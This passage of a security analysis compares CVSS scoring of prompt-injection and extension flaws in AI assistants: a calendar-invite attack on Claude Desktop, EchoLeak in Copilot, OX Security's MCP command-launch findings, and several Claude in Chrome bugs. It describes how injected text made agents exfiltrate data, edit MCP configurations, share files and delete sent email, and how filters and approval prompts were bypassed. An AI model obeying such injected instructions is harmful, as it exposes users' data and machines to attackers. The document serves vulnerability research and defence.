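A string called a vector records an assessor's choices. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that others can check the score, but LayerX's report gives only the score. *Zero-Click Remote Code Execution in Claude Desktop Extensions* (2026), a third-party advisory from Monachus Solutions, includes the vector usually attached to the case and describes the 10.0 as "self-assessed by LayerX". That vector describes a low-complexity attack over the network that requires no privileges or user interaction, with changed scope and high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

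Roy Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had based the score on CVSS versions 3.0 and 4.0. NVD's *CVSS v3 Equations*, which covers version 3.0, gives the same base formula as version 3.1. Under that formula, a flaw can score 10.0 only if it has a network attack vector, low complexity, no privileges required, no user interaction and changed scope. Even the smallest change, from no privileges required to low, reduces the score to 9.9. So if Paz applied version 3.0 correctly, he chose the same five values as the Monachus vector, whether or not Monachus got the vector from him.

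With those choices, D is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915. The impact is 6.66 − 0.61 = 6.05 and the exploitability is 3.89. Their sum multiplied by 1.08 is 10.73, which the cap reduces to 10.0. In the table, only the three disputed metrics vary, and the other five stay fixed.

| User interaction | Attack complexity | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Changed | 6.05 | 3.89 | 10.0 Critical |
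| Required | Low | Changed | 6.05 | 2.84 | 9.6 Critical |
| Required | High | Changed | 6.05 | 1.62 | 8.3 High |
| Required | Low | Unchanged | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 High |
| Required | High | Unchanged | 5.87 | 1.62 | 7.5 High |

The five fixed metrics are easier to defend. An attacker can send a calendar invitation from anywhere and needs no account on the victim's computer. Once the attacker's code runs with the user's permissions, it can read, alter or delete most of what the user cares about.

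FIRST's test for user interaction is whether the attacker can exploit the flaw alone, or whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process) must participate in some manner". In LayerX's demonstration, nothing happened until the user asked Claude to check the calendar and take care of what it found, which fits the rating "required". LayerX writes that the attack needs no user interaction, but also writes in the same report that "the entire interaction began with" the user's prompt. Monachus also scores interaction as none, even though it lists a sufficiently open-ended request as a prerequisite.

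LayerX could answer that making an ordinary request is just normal use of an assistant. The user never opened anything from the attacker or agreed to anything unusual. This fairly describes how little the victim did, but CVSS version 3.1 has only two values for user interaction, "None" and "Required".

Attack complexity is low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success". LayerX says its calendar entry triggers the attack reliably, which supports a "low" rating. But it also warns that small changes in wording can significantly alter a model's behaviour, which would support "high" if the attack works only some of the time. LayerX doesn't give a success rate, which would help settle the rating.

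FIRST excludes anything the user must do from attack complexity because user interaction already covers it, so the vagueness of the request can't lower the score twice. FIRST also tells assessors to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, so installing both extensions and letting Desktop Commander run without prompts don't change the base score. Anthropic relied on both points in its reply to LayerX. They bear on who is responsible, but they don't justify a lower score under FIRST's rules.

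**Scope.** LayerX calls the attack a violation of a trust boundary. FIRST says that, intuitively, scope changes when an attack breaches such a boundary, but its formal test requires two security authorities. LayerX mainly complains that local extensions run without a sandbox separating them from the rest of the computer. If so, the operating system governs Claude Desktop, Desktop Commander and the user's files under the same account, and scope is unchanged. Claude Desktop's own tool permissions could arguably form a separate authority, but LayerX says that nothing there separates the calendar from the command runner.

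Oddly, the score would have been higher if Anthropic had put extensions in a sandbox and an attacker had escaped from it. CVSS adds points when an attack crosses a security barrier, which counts as a change in scope, but it doesn't add points because the vendor failed to build one.

FIRST's wording seems to best support a score of 8.8, provided LayerX is right that the attack works reliably. But every score in the table is at least High, so Anthropic could not justify calling the attack minor even if it won the argument about scoring.

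Version 4.0 is harder to compare. Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?* explains that it replaces the arithmetic with a different method. Version 4.0 also divides required interaction into "passive", for ordinary use that happens to expose the victim, and "active", for deliberate steps. Paz's user arguably belongs under "passive", but the maximum score implies "none". Nobody can check how he scored this without his version 4.0 vector.

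### When a setting changes the score

In 2026 Manifold Security rated the severity of a flaw it had found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The flaw let another browser extension forge a click and start preset tasks. The Hacker News reports that Manifold rated it 7.7 in the default mode, where the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, and 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on. TechRadar gives the same scores.

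Neither account includes the vectors. If Manifold used version 3.1, it must have changed more than the user interaction metric, which alone can change a score by little more than one point. Perhaps it also rated the attack as more complex, or the damage as smaller, when the attack required user interaction.

Under FIRST's rule about configurations, a flaw would normally get one base score, calculated with the risky setting on. Separate scores for approvals on and off are more useful to someone deciding whether to switch approvals off. But the lower score depends on people reading the approval box, and Anthropic's own study of Claude Code found that fewer than one in seven testers refused a dangerous command. The default mode may therefore protect people less than a drop from Critical to High implies.

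### EchoLeak, a flaw with two official scores

Official assessors also disagree about severity, even when nobody disputes that a vulnerability exists. One example is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

The attack began with an email to an employee from outside the company, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

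*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that failed. The email got past a classifier meant to detect injected instructions. The image's address was in a form that Copilot's link filter missed. The third safeguard let the interface load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. It disclosed the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711 and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. "Weaponized" overstates a demonstration by researchers, and Johann Rehberger had already extracted private messages through a ChatGPT plugin in 2023.

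Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (Critical), while NVD scored it 7.5 (High). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scoring vectors, which differ on two of eight metrics.

| Assessor | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Changed | Low | 9.3 Critical |
| NVD | Unchanged | None | 7.5 High |

Microsoft's vector would score 8.2 if only the scope were changed and 8.6 if only the integrity rating were changed. NVD's reasons are not in the record. Microsoft's integrity rating seems better, since the attacker altered Copilot's answer as well as stealing data through it.

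Microsoft and NVD both chose "none" for user interaction, although the attack could not work until the employee used Copilot. This is the best precedent for LayerX's choice. If they had marked interaction as required, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5, which is Medium. Intruder lists another Copilot flaw whose vector marks interaction as required. That flaw involved redirecting people to an untrusted website, where a victim presumably has to follow a link.

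If assessors treated the calendar attack as Microsoft and NVD treated EchoLeak, they would score its user interaction as "none". With unchanged scope, its severity score would be 9.8 instead of 8.8. The cases differ slightly, because EchoLeak's victim could ask an ordinary question while LayerX's user handed over an open-ended task. Still, official assessors' practice is closer than FIRST's definition to LayerX's reading.

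### What a base score leaves out

Even a CVSS score that everyone accepted would not show how many people an attack is likely to hurt. In its guidance for version 3.1, FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

The success rate of an attack is especially hard to assess with language models, because the same text can work on one run and fail on the next. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded far more often within a hundred attempts than on the first. Under CVSS, the assessor must reduce such rates to either "low" or "high" complexity. An attack that rarely succeeds can still do harm when invitations are free to send. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who reached 1,000 suitable users would expect to get into about ten computers.

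The CVSS score also doesn't reflect how many users have the vulnerable pairing of extensions. FIRST excludes the number of customers from CVSS, and its configuration rule gives a rare pairing the same score as a common one. LayerX's figure of 10,000 users therefore did not affect the score.

Companies can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances using environmental metrics, which replace the base choices with local ones. FIRST gives the example of a service that normally runs with administrator privileges but has fewer on one company's machines, so the company rates the damage as low. An employer that confined Desktop Commander to a virtual machine with nothing important in it could do the same. Rating all three kinds of damage as low would reduce the calendar attack's score from 8.8 to 6.3.

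Approval prompts affect the severity score less. If an assessor has already counted the user's original request as interaction, adding a prompt before every command leaves the score at 8.8, because user interaction is rated "required" whether the user types one ordinary sentence or approves ten commands.

CVSS has temporal metrics that adjust a score as exploit code appears, a fix is released or the details are confirmed. Most publishers give only the base score, so few readers see the adjusted one. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), a record of a later Copilot flaw with the same vector as EchoLeak, lists a base score of 9.3 and a temporal score of 8.1. An official fix lowers a score by only 5%. A flaw that Microsoft has removed from every server can therefore still score above 8, which makes the temporal score a poor guide to present danger.

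According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4.0 base score also assumes the highest severity for threats and local conditions until someone supplies better information.

Other systems try to estimate whether attackers actually exploit a flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded "exploitation: none" for EchoLeak in June 2025, but noted that attackers could automate it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026, GCVE showed an estimate of about 7% for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of listed vulnerabilities, although the vendor had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. The later Copilot flaw had an EPSS estimate of about 0.5%. EchoLeak's fame may explain some of the difference. These estimates have little practical use once the vendor has fixed a flaw in a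 hosted service.

### Schemes for AI systems and the authority to score

Microsoft has its own severity classification for AI systems. It groups flaws by their effect, such as manipulating a model's response or altering the model itself, and rates them in words instead of numbers. These ratings may not match the CVSS bands. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5, which is High, and a Microsoft rating of Critical. A company that patches every "Critical" flaw first would need to know which scale the rating comes from.

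That flaw also shows how easily a score can differ between databases. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 8.2. STAR Labs' vector rates the integrity impact as none, but the list of metrics beside it rates it as low, and changing that one value raises the score from 7.5 to 8.2.

OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its 2025 draft combines a CVSS score with ratings for properties such as an agent's autonomy, its use of tools and its unpredictability. The combined score could be better than CVSS at reflecting the danger of letting an assistant chain tools together. But because the CVSS score is one of the inputs, any dispute over its ratings for scope or user interaction would also affect the combined score. Adoption appears limited so far. As of its last update in November 2026, the EchoLeak record had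 CVSS scores and CISA's assessment but no score from an AI-specific scheme.

Anyone may score a flaw with CVSS, provided they follow the guidelines set by FIRST, which owns the standard, and publish the vector. FIRST says the organisation maintaining a product usually produces the base score. Vendors know their products best, but they may want a low score, and a researcher who sells security products may want a high one.

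NVD provides a partial check by reviewing vendors' choices for each metric. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) put Microsoft's alignment with NVD at 82.2%, in the middle of three bands. NVD also explains some of its changes. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc. as of 09/05/2025* (2025) shows that NVD changed the privileges required for one attack from low to none because its analyst found that the attacker needed none.

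The calendar attack has had no such review. Anthropic didn't treat it as a vulnerability or score it, and Monachus listed no CVE for which NVD could have published a separate score.

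## Where a fix belongs: the protocol, the application or the developer

In April 2026, OX Security published a finding about MCP. Unlike the calendar attack, it led to a dozen CVEs, all for products built by volunteers and companies other than Anthropic. OX blamed code from Anthropic, which declined to change it. The Hacker News (2026) names the researchers as Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Mustafa Naamnih, Nir Zadok and Roni Bar.

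### What the official kits do

Most developers use an official software development kit (SDK) to handle MCP messages instead of writing that code themselves. The SDK is a library available for Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages. To connect to a local server over the STDIO transport, the developer gives the SDK a command, such as "python", and its arguments, such as the server's filename. The SDK has the operating system start that program, then exchanges opening messages with it.

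OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* shows that the kit will start any program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the program has run. A command that deletes files, for example, will already have deleted them. This order is hard to avoid because the kit can't check whether a program is an MCP server until the program is running.

Whether this matters depends on who wrote the command. A programmer who adds a server on their own laptop could have typed the same command into a terminal, so the kit gives them no new power. Penligent notes that a local client must start something to talk to a local server. The command is dangerous when an application takes it from someone the application's owner never chose to trust. A stranger might type it into a form on a public web server or put it in a marketplace entry, or a coding assistant might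 write it into a configuration file after reading a malicious web page.

In OX's code examples, the safe and unsafe versions are nearly identical, but the safe one contains a fixed command while the unsafe one passes along whatever the user entered. OX complains that nothing in the kit warns a developer who writes the unsafe version.

### How strangers' commands got in

OX Security's research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source tool that let people add their own STDIO servers, according to ITPro. OX found the same pattern elsewhere, made more than 30 disclosures and ran commands on six live services. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the results into four groups.

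Most of the products are web applications with a settings page for MCP servers. LangFlow, an open-source AI framework owned by IBM, gave a session token to any visitor, so a stranger could add an MCP server entry whose command ran on the machine hosting LangFlow. Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register for one.

Flowise and Upsonic had anticipated the problem and permitted only certain programs, such as Python and npm. But the applications checked only the program's name, not its arguments, so OX got past the restriction by using arguments that make some permitted programs run something else.

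In a third family of flaws, the interface offered only remote connections but the server still accepted STDIO. OX altered a request as it left the browser and ran commands on the production servers of Letta, a platform for AI agents. DocsGPT had the same weakness.

The last family consists of coding assistants that can edit their own MCP configuration. OX's main post lists its test of the registries as a family in place of the hidden STDIO option.

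### Windsurf

Windsurf was the only coding tool in which OX could complete the attack without the user approving anything. Its assistant can write to the file that lists the user's MCP servers. In the demonstration, the victim visits the attacker's site and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. The site serves Windsurf different content, which includes an instruction to add a server. Windsurf follows the instruction, changes the file without showing the edit, and starts the new server. The kit accepts the command in the file without checking it, so the attacker's command runs.

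OX calls this zero-click. The victim does nothing after Windsurf receives the prompt, but must first visit the site and copy the prompt. NVD still scored user interaction as "none", according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-30615*, and gave the flaw 8.0 (High), while OX rates it Critical. Marking interaction as required would lower the NVD score to 7.3.

OX found a similar route in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these tools ask for at least one approval before the file changes. OX's main post also lists Cursor as "zero-click", which contradicts OX's own advisory and FAQ. The vendors don't consider an approved edit a vulnerability, even if the user never saw what it contained. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, so the practical difference between Windsurf and the other tools may be smaller than a single CVE suggests.

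A patch to Windsurf would close the zero-click route. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* points out that anyone able to write to the configuration file could still get code executed, and that a project containing a crafted file would still need only one approval to do the same.

### Checking the CVE numbers

In August, OX Security's main post still assigned CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz, a design tool. The advisory gives Jaaz a different number, CVE-2026-30616, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms it. The evidence for Bisheng's number is weaker. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955 · Undefined · Undefined* (2026) lists CVE-2026-33224 without a score or a product, although its description mentions Bisheng.

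GCVE (2026) confirms the number for Windsurf. That record doesn't independently confirm the attack, because Tenable's *CVE-2026-30615* lists OX's advisory as the reference. The other numbers in the table come from OX.

| Product | CVE | How the command gets in | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings, or a hostile page the user visits | No fix listed |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, after login | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
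| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings, after login | No fix listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings, with open registration | Patched |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | No fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
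| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments to a permitted program | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments to a permitted program | Patched, though OX's version range conflicts |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Injected text edits the configuration | No fix listed |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | STDIO option missing from the interface | Hosted service patched |

Some of these entries may be out of date. OX Security's status column was the same in August as in April, so developers may have fixed products still marked "reported". Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33070 · Jaaz · Jaaz* (2026) had no information about a fixed version of Jaaz, but that entry dates from April.

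The claim that Flowise released a patch comes from Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. OX's advisory lists Flowise versions *after* 3.1.0 as affected, which could be explained by a reversed inequality sign. DocsGPT is described as "patched", but people running their own copy may still have been exposed. The advisory says the company had fixed its own website, yet lists version 0.15.0, then the latest, as affected. Letta also fixed its hosted service. The advisory gives no CVE for Letta or LangFlow.

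OX rates the Jaaz flaw as Critical, but its public score is 7.3. That score is based on low ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is odd for a flaw whose description includes "full compromise". Rating all three as high would raise the score to 9.8.

### Where 150 million and 200,000 come from

OX Security's headline figures are up to 200,000 servers and more than 150 million downloads of the MCP kits in four languages. Patch Day Alert calls the download figure plausible but unverified, and inflated by automated downloads. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives the figure as "50M+" in its text, presumably a typing error.

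Even an accurate download count would be a poor measure of exposure, because it would include downloads for applications that always start the same local server with a command no outsider can change.

According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX found 7,000 servers on public addresses with STDIO active and extrapolated the figure of 200,000 from them, or about 29 estimated servers for every one found. Active STDIO on a public server also doesn't prove that a stranger can write its configuration.

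OX's smaller figure for LangFlow is more informative because it counts installations of a product that OX had shown could be attacked without a login. OX found more than 915 publicly accessible LangFlow installations through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, though some owners may have added protections.

### Anthropic's reply and the best case for it

OX says it repeatedly recommended a root fix and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". OX quotes only that word. In OX's paraphrase, Anthropic also said that the STDIO model is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking input. Critics who attack Anthropic for the phrase "secure default" are therefore attacking OX's wording, which may not be close to Anthropic's.

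A local server that communicates over HTTP may accept connections from other programs on the computer, or even from a web page. One that uses STDIO communicates only with the application that started it, which is why the Model Context Protocol recommends STDIO to developers of local servers. STDIO can reasonably be called a secure default for the connection, but the command that opens the connection may still be unsafe.

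The stronger defence, which also applies to build programs, is that the transport's purpose is to start the program it is given. ARMO, a security company, accepts that OX's research is real but lists other files on a programmer's computer that can make tools run commands without MCP, including editor tasks, Git hooks and the installation scripts in JavaScript packages.

ARMO's comparison fits a configuration file on someone's own machine better than it fits LangFlow, where a website visitor supplied the command. The owner of the LangFlow machine approved nothing, so Anthropic's statement to ITPro that the attack requires explicit user permission doesn't fit that case.

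Other maintainers gave similar answers. The maintainers of LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, told OX that validating input is "the responsibility of the application author", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Those of FastMCP, another library, replied that STDIO starts a program "by design". Some vendors told OX that they ran the commands inside a sandbox, away from other customers' data. OX accepts this but says an attacker could still use the free computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

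### The remedies compared

OX suggested to Anthropic that the kit accept only commands the developer had listed in advance, leaving users to choose among them. Alternatively, the developer could be required to switch on a clearly named unsafe option before the kit would accept arbitrary commands. OX also proposed "manifest-only execution", which presumably means the kit would start only servers described in an approved file.

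| Change | Who makes it | What it should stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe option, off by default | Kit | Developers passing on user input without realising the risk | Applications that switch it on |
| Fixed list of complete commands | Kit, using the developer's list | Commands from web forms and altered requests | Products whose users need to add any server |
| Manifest-only launch | Kit | Commands that nobody has approved | Harmful servers with an approved manifest |
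| Input checks | Each application | Routes the developer thought of | Mistakes like Flowise's |
| Showing each configuration change before it takes effect | Coding tool | Silent edits like Windsurf's | Users who approve without reading |

Flowise's allowlist failed because it restricted which programs could run but not the arguments passed to them. A universal allowlist in the kit would probably fail the same way, since it would have to permit Python and npx, which people commonly use to start MCP servers. The version OX proposed to Anthropic is better because the developer fixes the whole command. That would suit a web application with a handful of known servers. Claude Desktop and Cursor would have to turn the restriction off, because they exist partly to let people add servers that the applications' makers don't know about.

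The kit also can't determine who wrote the command, because it receives the same text whether the user typed it, a stranger submitted it or the assistant wrote it after reading a web page. Only the application can distinguish these cases. Windsurf is therefore responsible for its flaw, and Letta is responsible for its decision to leave STDIO available on a server whose interface never offered it.

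But leaving everything to applications has gone badly. The advisory lists five related flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* argues that the present approach puts the work on tens of thousands of developers, many of whom are not security engineers. A safer default in the shared code is worth some inconvenience when this many teams, including one within the MCP project, make the same mistake.

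OX's "unsafe" option looks like the best first step. Developers would have to add one line to keep the present behaviour, but they would lose no functionality. Some would copy the line without thinking, but others would notice that a form on their website can start programs, which the kit doesn't currently alert them to.

A change to the kits would protect downstream users only after developers installed the new version, so OX overstates its case in claiming that the change would protect them "instantly". A kit that rejected existing commands would also break applications until someone adapted them. The fix does not require a new protocol, because the kit could reject a command without changing any message between client and server.

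### The project's rules before and after the report

The MCP project had written about dangerous startup commands well before April 2026. Delimarsky (2025) proposed the consent rule for one-click installers in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, but conceded that users might approve malicious commands anyway. The rule covers an application that helps its user install a server, but doesn't directly address cases where a stranger fills in a web form or an assistant edits the file itself.

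According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic updated a security policy after OX's first report to recommend that people use STDIO adapters "with caution". On 4 April 2026, the Python kit's *Security Policy* contained only instructions for reporting flaws. By mid-July, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covered all the official kits and included a passage on STDIO. It explains that a malicious server can already run code because someone has started it, and that a malicious client already controls any server it starts. The kit does not protect either from the other and "is not a sandbox".

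This is clear and useful, but it describes a different attacker from OX's, who is a third person who gets an honest client to start the wrong program. The same policy counts "implementation bugs such as injection" as vulnerabilities when they arise from the specification or the kits, so OX could argue that its finding is in scope. Anthropic could reply that the injection happens in the application, before the kit receives anything. The passage on STDIO doesn't settle this, because it excludes reports whose only impact is that one side can crash the other or deny it service, and OX demonstrated much more than that.

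The best-practice guide seems to have changed as well. Spinchange's summary of the May 2026 version lists no section on STDIO proxies, which are separate services that start servers on an application's behalf. The July version has a section on them, which states that STDIO "is not inherently vulnerable" but that a proxy can turn a flaw in a web page into control of the computer. It recommends, but does not mandate, sandboxing the servers a proxy starts and requiring extra authorisation for dangerous commands. The guide says this warning doesn't apply to direct use of STDIO.

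Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in December 2025, four months before OX published. A decision to change the kits would therefore go through a project with other members. The refusal may no longer have been Anthropic's alone, since *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE*, by practiceoverflow, reports that an MCP working group met soon after the disclosure and put off a protocol-level fix, while speeding up work on permissions and audit trails.

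Anthropic still has a large part in the security work. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, adopted in June 2026, sets up an interest group open to anyone. Both of its facilitators, one of whom is Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, and the four other listed members come from GitHub, Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and Broadcom. The group can examine process isolation for STDIO and propose changes, and it is working on how the kits' maintainers disclose vulnerabilities. Its first agenda has six items, including whether a tool that changes after approval needs approving again, but none would restrict which commands the kits will start.

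## Which flaws were fixed, and how fast

Anthropic declined to act on LayerX's calendar report and on OX's finding about the MCP kits. But since 2025 it has fixed some other reported flaws within weeks, partly fixed others, and in one case decided to withdraw the affected feature. One plausible explanation is that a vendor can quickly patch a coding error, but not a danger that comes from a feature's purpose.

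The table compares six findings about Claude. "Trusted" means a component acted on something without adequately checking where it came from. Koi, the security company that found the malicious line in postmark-mcp, reported the command injection bugs and ShadowPrompt. LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, Manifold Security reported the forged click and the permission-skipping mode, and Gal Weizman's company, Forever Security, reported ThisBash. All six are researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

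| Finding | What trusted what | Reported | Anthropic's answer | What shipped | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection in three desktop extensions | The extensions trusted text from the model | 3 July 2025 | Confirmed as high severity | Full fix on 28 August 2025 | Nothing known |
| ShadowPrompt | Claude in Chrome trusted every address under claude.ai | 26 December 2025 | Confirmed the next day | Stricter address check on 15 January 2026 | Trust in any script on claude.ai itself |
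| ClaudeBleed | Claude in Chrome trusted any script on claude.ai | 27 April 2026 | Duplicate, with a fix on its way | Extra approval prompts on 6 May, later a list of fixed tasks | A complete fix still pending in May |
| Forged click | Claude in Chrome trusted a click made by a script | 21 May 2026 | Closed as part of ClaudeBleed | No fix by 7 July | Later status unclear |
| Permission-skipping mode | The side panel trusted a setting in its own address | 21 May 2026 | Closed as informative | No change by 7 July | Later status unclear |
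| ThisBash | Claude Desktop trusted a signed-in session on claude.ai | 14 May 2026 | Valid, but a duplicate | No patch; shutdown due to start on 7 December | Possibly the same weakness in other features |

### Fixed within two months

Koi's *PromptJacking* describes a bug in the Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes extensions for Claude Desktop. Anthropic wrote all three, and people had downloaded them more than 350,000 times. Each extension inserted text from the model, such as a web address to open, into a script that could also run commands. The bug closely resembles SQL injection. The code didn't check for characters that would end the address early, so an attacker could write an address that also ran a command.

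An attack required the victim to have one of the extensions and to ask a question that led Claude to the attacker's web page, such as Koi's example of where to play paddle in Brooklyn. The page also had to get Claude to open the crafted address. Koi's tests created a harmless file to prove that a command had run.

Anthropic gave the bugs a CVSS score of 8.9 (High). It began with partial fixes and completed the repair in version 0.1.9, eight weeks after the report. The new code treats every character in the address as text. Koi confirmed on 19 September 2025 that the fix worked.

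Koi's attack works much like LayerX's calendar attack. But an extension for opening web pages doesn't need to run a stranger's command, so Anthropic could fix the error without removing anything users wanted. Desktop Commander, by contrast, is meant to run commands. It also came from an outside developer, whereas Anthropic owned the faulty code in Koi's case, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of flaw or who owned the code mattered more.

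Koi's next finding concerned Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. According to Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, the assistant had more than three million users and accepted instructions from any page on claude.ai or its subdomains. Anthropic had built this feature for a demonstration shown to new users. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA (a test that distinguishes people from bots) from an outside company, Arkose Labs. An old version was still online, with a bug that let other websites run scripts inside it.

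A malicious website could load the old CAPTCHA invisibly and use it to send Claude any instruction. The victim only had to have the assistant installed and visit the site. Claude then acted with access to the victim's accounts, and Koi showed that an attacker could steal a Google access token.

Anthropic fixed its part of the flaw in 20 days by accepting messages only from claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January 2026, then reopened it two days later because the CAPTCHA bug still endangered people with older versions of the assistant. Koi reported that bug to Arkose on 3 February, and Arkose fixed it on 19 February. Koi praised Anthropic's response.

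The January fix stopped Koi's attack by preventing outside websites from using the channel for new users. But any script running on claude.ai could still use it. Other browser extensions can run scripts there, and LayerX used the channel that way in April.

### ClaudeBleed and the partial fix

Browser extensions such as ad blockers work by adding scripts to the pages a user visits. Claude in Chrome could detect that a message came from claude.ai, but not whether Anthropic's code or another extension's script had sent it. LayerX researcher Aviad Gispan explained the problem, according to Shrivastava's *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*.

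LayerX built a test extension that sent LayerX's own instructions to Claude. In the demonstrations, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied code from a private GitHub repository. It also emailed a summary of the user's last five messages to an outside address, then deleted the sent email. LayerX also got past Claude's requests for approval, partly because Anthropic had not tied each approval to a particular action.

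The victim had to have the hostile extension installed alongside Claude's. LayerX stresses that its extension declared no special permissions, but it still had to be configured to run a script on claude.ai. An attacker could get a hostile extension installed by publishing an attractive one or taking over one that people already used. That is harder than setting up a website, which was all ShadowPrompt required.

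Anthropic replied to LayerX's report within a day, saying that it duplicated an earlier one and that engineers had already prepared a fix that "removes the affected message handler", the code that received the instructions. Version 1.0.70 came out on 6 May, nine days after the report, but LayerX found that it still contained the handler. Anthropic had instead added approval prompts in Claude's side panel, where a script on a web page couldn't click them.

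These prompts helped only users who had kept the default mode, "Ask before acting". If a user had chosen "Act without asking", LayerX's attack worked as before. LayerX also reported that a hostile extension could open a separate side panel that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode. By that account, the prompts didn't reliably protect users in the default mode either.

Later in May, Anthropic also replaced free-form instructions from the page with a list of nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News, so a hostile script could choose a task but not write its own. Manifold tested this arrangement in version 1.0.72. LayerX's statement that attackers can still exploit ClaudeBleed is therefore well supported for version 1.0.70 but too broad for later versions. However, Anthropic told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix".

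### The forged click

Three of the nine tasks were practice exercises, and three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A task started when the user clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced a click, but Claude in Chrome didn't check which. Another extension could therefore create the button and click it.

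According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Ax Sharma found that the check was missing. He demonstrated the trigger by running a short script in the browser's developer console. A real attacker would again need an extension that could run scripts on claude.ai. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything.

The possible harm is smaller than with ClaudeBleed because the attacker can't change the wording of the task, and the results appear in a side panel that scripts on the page can't read. So having Claude open someone's inbox doesn't by itself deliver the messages to the attacker. But a stranger's script should not be able to make Claude read anyone's email, and Manifold considered the flaw critical for people who had switched the approvals off.

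Manifold also found a setting in the side panel's web address that turned off permission checks. A red banner warned the user only after the session had started. Only Anthropic's extension could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another bug to exploit it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label for reports that it doesn't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. Its reason was that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

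That is a fair answer to a report without a working attack. But LayerX had described opening a side panel without permission checks in version 1.0.70, about two weeks earlier. If that attack used the same setting, the bug needed for a working attack had existed very recently. Anthropic could remove the risk by always starting the panel in the asking mode, as Manifold suggested.

The Hacker News downloaded version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and examined all 90 of its JavaScript files. Both weaknesses remained unchanged nearly seven weeks after Manifold's report.

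Their status in December is less certain. In mid-July The Hacker News found no CVE for either problem and no advisory from Anthropic. Anthropic made the assistant generally available on all paid plans in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). The announcement emphasised defences against prompt injection, but those defences wouldn't stop a forged click, which doesn't rely on hostile text to fool the model.

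### ThisBash and the retirement of Dispatch

Forever found that Dispatch, the feature for sending tasks to Claude Desktop from a phone, also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website had no link to Dispatch. An extension running on that site could therefore send tasks to the desktop application as if it were the user.

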